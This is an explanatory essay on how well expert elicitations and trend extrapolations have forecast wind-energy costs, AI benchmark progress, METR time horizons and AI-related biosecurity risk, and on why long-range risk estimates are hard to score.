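| Leading experts, median case, by 2030 | 27% |
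| All experts, low-cost case, by 2030 | 44% |
| What happened, by 2019 | 28% to 36% |

Costs fell further in five years than the typical expert had expected them to fall in sixteen, and they were well below the experts' low-cost path for 2019. Offshore wind costs followed a similar pattern, falling 28% to 49%.

The experts missed badly, but their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to 163 independent ones. If they had all read the same reports, and their low estimates each had a true 10% chance of being too high, nearly all of them would be wrong together about one time in ten. The experts may also have been more wrong about timing than about how cheap wind could get. If costs had stayed at their 2019 level until 2030, they would be within the range the experts gave for that year, which ran from almost no change to a fall of 44%. Wiser and colleagues say that five years may be too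 soon to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

They also reply that other forecasting methods available in 2015 did no better. From 2014 to 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Those figures imply that capacity grew by about three-quarters of a doubling, so an analyst using the historical learning rates would have forecast a fall of only 8% to 14%. For offshore wind, some studies showed costs rising from 2000 to 2014, so extrapolating the trend would probably have predicted further increases. The experts at least expected costs to start falling. Engineering studies did no better, and Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) concludes that virtually all the forecasts from that time were wrong.

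This finding and the contest that the models won are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A learning curve fitted to onshore wind data in 2015 would have given about the same wrong median as the experts did. The models did better in the contest partly because their ranges were wide enough to allow for a surprise. Wiser and colleagues defend elicitation as one of the only methods that can directly estimate the probability of different outcomes, but that is hard to accept because Farmer and Lafond's random walk, published in 2015, does so too.

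For offshore wind, the leading experts were more accurate than the others. For onshore wind, the better forecasters tended to know whole wind farms and markets instead of single components, and to know more than one region. Accuracy did not depend on whether experts worked for a company, a university or a government. The more accurate experts had also forecast lower costs and left a wider gap between their median and low cases. That last finding is of limited use, because a very fast fall in costs favours anyone who leaned towards low costs, and the same experts would have been the least accurate if costs had stalled.

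Wiser and colleagues got answers from 140 experts in their second survey, in 2020, and changed several parts of the method. The 2015 survey had supplied a default figure for the 2014 cost, which about 80% of the experts left unchanged. In 2020, every expert had to supply their own figure for the 2019 cost. They also had to describe the sites they had in mind, such as the wind speed onshore or the water depth offshore, so that the analysts could separate the effects of better technology from those of better locations. The form included a calculator for the cost of capital because many wind engineers know little about project finance.

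The new panel expected costs to fall by 17% to 35% by 2035 and by 37% to 49% by 2050, depending on the kind of wind power. The costs it expected for 2050 were about half those the 2015 panel had expected, but the percentage falls were much the same in both surveys. The experts had started from the new, lower cost and expected roughly the old rate of progress from there. For onshore wind, the implied learning rate was 13%, close to the historical average, as if the rapid fall in costs over the previous five years had been a one-off. The first target year was 2025, so analysts can now begin to check whether the rapid fall was a one-off.

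### Why costs fell faster than the experts expected

The organisers had told the experts to ignore general economic conditions, and then interest rates fell to historic lows and steel got cheaper, so part of the gap between the forecasts and actual costs may not be forecasting error. But Wiser and colleagues estimate that allowing for these changes closes the gap by only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind, which leaves a fall of more than 20% in five years.

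Changes in the market probably mattered more. Many governments stopped paying wind farms a fixed price and made developers bid against one another in auctions, which lowered costs throughout the supply chain. Growing demand for offshore wind let companies industrialise the production of foundations and turbines, as well as installation. As lenders and builders came to understand the risks, they set aside less money for things going wrong.

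Turbines also grew faster than expected. The experts had correctly named turbine size as the most important source of savings. They expected the typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, but it had already reached 7 by 2019. Onshore turbines in Europe and North America had completed 44% to 48% of their expected growth after 31% of the forecast period. So the experts understood the engineering fairly well but misjudged how quickly buyers would demand larger turbines. The briefings on policy and markets that widened forecasters' ranges in the pilot by Savage and colleagues address this kind of mistake.

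Anchoring on the default cost figure is a weaker explanation. If that figure had made experts too cautious, those who had to supply their own in 2020 should have forecast larger percentage falls, but they did not. The comparison is imperfect because many of the experts were different and wind technology had developed for another five years. Experts can also anchor on the current price when the survey doesn't state it.

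Forecasters may also be reluctant to predict big changes in general, because someone who wrongly forecasts an 80% fall in cost looks more foolish than someone who wrongly forecasts 20% along with many others. Quartz reports that Gambhir, who led a 2021 paper on improving clean energy forecasts, compared various forecasts of offshore wind costs with the global average since 2014 and found that costs had fallen faster than any of them predicted. According to Savage and colleagues, the cost of solar in 2019 was already below the lowest values that experts had given for 2030.

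But experts' reluctance to risk their reputations can't explain why the models also missed. Meng and colleagues think the whole energy sector changed, as widespread policies and social and market forces pushed several technologies forward at once. Extrapolating a trend assumes that the forces behind it will stay about the same. The main argument for asking experts is that they could, in principle, foresee such a change, but on the whole they did not.

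Trancik (2021), one of the researchers behind the 62-technology test, commented on the contest in *Testing and improving technology forecasts for better climate policy*. Trancik notes that nobody fully understands why technologies improve at such different rates, a gap that affects both methods. The costs of solar energy and lithium-ion batteries have fallen by more than 95%, while the cost of nuclear plants in the United States has risen. Trancik also asks whether progress would have been faster if forecasters in 1990 had foreseen how cheap some of these technologies would become.

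If Wright's law is even roughly right, and costs fall as cumulative production grows, forecasts can affect the costs they predict. A ministry that expects solar power to stay expensive will buy little of it, so production will grow slowly, the cost will stay high, and the forecast will look accurate. A forecast that costs will fall can likewise help lower them. The accuracy record of energy forecasts therefore partly reflects which ones governments believed.

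### Checks since 2021

Later comparisons mostly give similar results. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together suggest that battery packs will cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The forecasts come from the general literature, so they are stronger evidence against the accuracy of experts than against careful elicitation.

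The same paper recommends learning curves as the default. Battery costs have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, production has grown by 60% a year, and the paper forecasts a cost of $27 in 2050. But at those rates, costs would fall from $100 to $27 in four doublings, or about six years. The 2050 forecast therefore depends heavily on when and how much growth slows, which the learning curve doesn't predict.

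Forecasts that use neither method have done no better. Integrated assessment models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and governments use them to compare climate policies. According to Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, models run between 2010 and 2020 assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year, but they fell by about 15%. Over a decade, those rates would reduce costs by 23% and 80% respectively. Some of these models also set a minimum cost, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below it. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as overly pessimistic, above all for solar power and batteries.

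Altiorem was summarising work by Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), who used the newer style of trend forecast. Their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050, if the world moves quickly to clean energy, runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a twentyfold spread. Few experts would offer a range that wide in an interview, but the record suggests that such ranges may be about right.

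Models still depend on judgement, as work on electrolysers shows. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, looked at the two kinds in the 2021 contest, alkaline electrolysers and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which need scarce metals such as platinum and iridium. An analyst can put both on one shared learning curve, on the theory that lessons from making one kind help in making the other, or give each its own curve. Analysts can also split the curves between Chinese and Western manufacturers, since trade barriers may stop them learning from each other.

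Whether PEM electrolysers share a learning curve with other electrolysers affects their projected cost because it changes how many doublings a given amount of new capacity represents. The world already has about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, almost all alkaline. On a shared curve, adding another 24 gigawatts is one doubling, which cuts the cost by 20% at a 20% learning rate. If PEM electrolysers had their own curve starting at 1.6 gigawatts, the same addition would be four doublings and would cut the cost by 59%. In Atouife and Jenkins's projections, PEM electrolysers stay more expensive than Western alkaline ones if the curve is shared, but eventually become cheaper if it is not.

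Even for a well-documented technology, analysts must choose which historical period to project from, and the historical data can't settle which is the better guide. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives silicon solar modules a learning rate of 32% for 2006 to 2020 and 25% for the past 40 years. After five more doublings of cumulative production, modules would cost 15% of today's price at the first rate and 24% at the second.

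Modellers usually make these choices alone and without stating a probability. Experts may be better placed to make them than to forecast the cost itself. Much like the design ratings that Sievert and colleagues use, an analyst could ask people who build electrolysers how likely it is that PEM factories benefit from experience in alkaline ones, run the model under both assumptions, and weight the results by the probabilities they give.

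## How accurate AI elicitations have been

Researchers began collecting AI forecasts later than energy forecasts, but AI forecasts already have a track record because they cover shorter periods than most energy forecasts. Forecasters have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. There is much less evidence about forecasts of how people use those capabilities, and some of those forecasts have been too early.

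### The persuasion tournament, three years on

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have outcomes. Four of the 38 concern how AI systems perform on tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

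| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Neither group forecast the four outcomes well, but the specialists gave each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four came from the same rapid progress in language models, so they count for little more than one question and favour the specialists by about 3 to 1. If the outcomes had been independent, multiplying the ratios would have favoured the specialists by about 65 to 1.

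The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median specialist had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and green technology. Their better accuracy on AI, where progress was fast, may therefore come from a general tendency to expect change more than from any special insight into AI.

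The energy record covers only technologies that companies had built in quantity, and experts were mostly too pessimistic about them. But forecasters were far too optimistic about air capture plants, which hardly anyone had built.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so pooling forecasts mattered several times more than which group was asked. Educated members of the public were only about as accurate as a participant at the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

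Individual participants were also less accurate than two formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Their pooled forecasts may have beaten the first formula but did not beat the second. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no nuclear attack, for example, scores well until one happens. Metaculus reports that its pooled forecasts on AI questions robustly beat naive baselines, so the tournament result may not hold for AI questions in general.

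### Forecasts from 2016 and 2021

The tournament's participants had some warning that forecasters could underestimate AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, where the best score was then about 7%, the median forecast was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. The forecasters had expected AI to take four years, until 2025, to reach about 50% on MATH, a prediction that Steinhardt thought surprisingly bold, but it took one year. Progress was slower than they expected on a benchmark that tests how well AI systems resist images designed to fool them.

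The MATH result came out as the tournament was starting. Participants had until October to take it into account, but they still underestimated later progress on MATH.

Older forecasts come from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the first in Grace and colleagues' series. Respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. The results have been uneven, as four of the milestones show.

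| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | An AI system beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do this by then |
| Write a school history essay that would earn high marks | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates | About 2050 | A DeepSeek system scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |

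A strict teacher might dispute the essay result, but the Putnam milestone was clearly met, about 25 years earlier than forecast. This was the largest error, and the task calls for short written answers that a marker can check. The laundry milestone, which requires physical manipulation, came later than forecast. Both errors fit the suggestion that analysts could forecast from a task's features instead of asking experts for dates.

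Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at everything can't be checked yet, but the way they have changed is informative. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to about 18 while eight years passed. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2138 to 2164 and then, a year later, to 2116. No news could justify moving the date 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, so much of that movement is noise.

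Sarma and colleagues argue that the general move towards earlier dates is a robust signal, because prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power have moved the same way. But everyone who makes these forecasts watches the same new AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

### A virology result that arrived years early

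In the institute's biosecurity study, forecasters estimated how much certain AI abilities would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI would not match a team of virologists on a virology test until after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after they answered, the institute and the test's makers had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. AI had probably also gained a second ability covered by the institute's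 study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The median forecasts for most abilities in that study were between 2030 and 2040.

The error matters because matching the virologists was one of the conditions that raised the median specialist's estimate of the risk in 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the condition is taken literally, it was met in 2025 and the estimate should now be 1.5%.

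Later answers suggest that experts don't believe this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey that the institute worked on from August 2025, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. Their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, so if anything the median should have been higher.

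The two panels had different members, so the gap doesn't imply that any individual was inconsistent. But it probably stems partly from how people answer conditional questions. The first panel had to suppose that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. Someone who expected that in the 2030s would have been imagining a world in which AI in general had advanced startlingly fast, and 1.5% may have been a reasonable estimate of the risk in that world. In fact, AI passed this one test early while much else stayed the same. A conditional estimate is therefore hard to use when the condition is met long before the experts expected.

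### Too high a forecast for novices in the laboratory

The second survey tested forecasters on a question much closer to harm than a written test. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of summer 2025, some of them without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

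The table compares the forecasts, which the panel made before seeing any results, with the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded. A trial this small can't show that language models were useless, because a true success rate of 10% could easily produce four successes. But the results are strong evidence against the forecasts. If the true rate with language models had been even the superforecasters' 16%, fewer than 1% of such trials would have produced four or fewer successes.

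The profession that expected AI to need years to match virologists on a written test thus overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the lab. The people with the most laboratory experience made the worst forecasts of the trial, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about superforecasters from a single trial.

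After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of this agreement may be deference to one another.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Superforecasters and large surveys have tended to underestimate AI's abilities, but some people close to the industry have overestimated them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by the end of August 2025. The best score was 75%, as a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* pointed out at the time. Another commenter noted that one of the scenario's curves showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The following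 spring, the longest was still 1.5 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's estimates passed eight hours in February 2026, so that expectation was about six months early.

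A year later, Greenblatt erred in the other direction. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

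Nearly all forecasts of AI adoption and economic effects have yet to resolve. LEAP's forecast of driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips in 2027 resolves a year from now. The tournament's questions about the software industry's share of the US economy and about employment in rich countries resolve in 2030. Until then, the closest evidence comes from ordinary office work, where AI's performance has lagged far behind its benchmark scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster could therefore predict benchmark scores perfectly and still expect companies to replace staff sooner than they do.

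### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

The main rival to asking experts about AI abilities is to extend a line through METR's time horizons. METR runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time the task takes a person, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

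METR's original estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a January 2026 revision that found a much faster trend since 2024, with a doubling about every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours 14 months later, in February 2026. Starting from o1, the seven-month trend gives two hours and 40 minutes for that date, and a four-month trend gives about seven and a half hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the old trend was clearly too slow and the newer one was compatible with the result.

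Experts did about as well as the older trend in AI time horizons. LEAP's median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which METR's results had nearly reached before the survey closed. Over the remaining eight months, the older trend, which doubles every seven months, gives 3.3 hours, and the newer one, which doubles every four months, gives six. The panellists may not have used a trend line, but the newer one would have given them a better forecast. Extrapolation also takes almost no effort, and anyone can redo it the day a new model appears.

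An analyst extrapolating a trend must choose which years to fit, and in early 2025 only a few models supported the faster trend. Asking experts how likely that trend was to continue would have given the analyst information that the fitted line could not.

### Where the trend becomes unreliable

The trend depends on measurements that have become less reliable as AI has improved. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

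The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in these times could cut the leading models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%, and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI was almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes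 and o1 had one of 40, so most of the growth between them fell in the range where difficulty barely changes. An analyst who fitted a trend to those years could mistake this effect of the time scale for rapid progress.

METR's latest update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Growth has stayed exponential on tasks that can be checked automatically, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

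Data from inside AI companies show that the benchmark can differ greatly from daily work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

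Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to each task, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Researchers may also hand over harder and vaguer work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the tenfold difference alone cannot explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. Forecasting how much work AI will do requires an estimate of how benchmark results translate into practice, and it is better to ask experts for that estimate than for the next benchmark score.

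A trend line also can't predict how many criminals will use a model, whether a law would stop them, or what happens if AI begins to speed up its own development. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, a line fitted to the company's scores up to October 2025 would have predicted only about half of its progress since then. Some economists think higher spending explains much of the acceleration, in which case the acceleration could fade when spending stops growing.

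### Why nobody can score most risk estimates

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012, times as likely if the first forecaster is right. It would take about 247 such years in a row to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the second by five to one, but a government wants to know who is right before an epidemic happens.

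Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred. Other estimates concern situations that may never arise. In the biosecurity study, specialists estimated a 1.25% yearly risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders. At most one of these scenarios will happen, so nobody will be able to observe the difference in risk that the safeguards make. A warning can also lead governments to prevent the harm it describes, making the forecast look too pessimistic. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes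 are hard to find.

Analysts can partly check a person's estimates by testing whether they fit together, for example by converting them to another period. If the risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would mean a 20% chance of at least one such epidemic in 75 years, and 1.5% would mean 68%. An expert who accepts 1.5% a year but rejects 68% over 75 years should revise one of the two. This check can expose careless answers, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

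A second check uses early indicators, which are measurable steps on the way to the harm. The two for biological risk gave conflicting signals. The first panel's estimates implied that the virology test result multiplied the risk by five, while the second panel cut its estimate by a third because of the laboratory trial. The trial is probably the better guide, because attackers have to do the laboratory work as well as answer questions about it. Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts for repeat trials. Their respondents expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. If a later trial produced that result, a regulator could use the higher estimate at once. Jackson and colleagues discuss a more general version, in which a network of linked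 probabilities lets analysts revise a risk estimate as new test results and incident reports arrive. Experts must still estimate how strong the links are.

Analysts could also trust the long-range forecasts of the people who did best on short-term questions. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, but most participants were about equally accurate, so the test had little chance of detecting a link. Giving more weight to the more accurate group might not change the combined estimate much anyway. The specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI average 1.7%. Weighting the specialists three to one for their better record on AI questions raises this to 2.3%, and even the exaggerated 65 to 1 gives only 3.0%.

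The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably would not.
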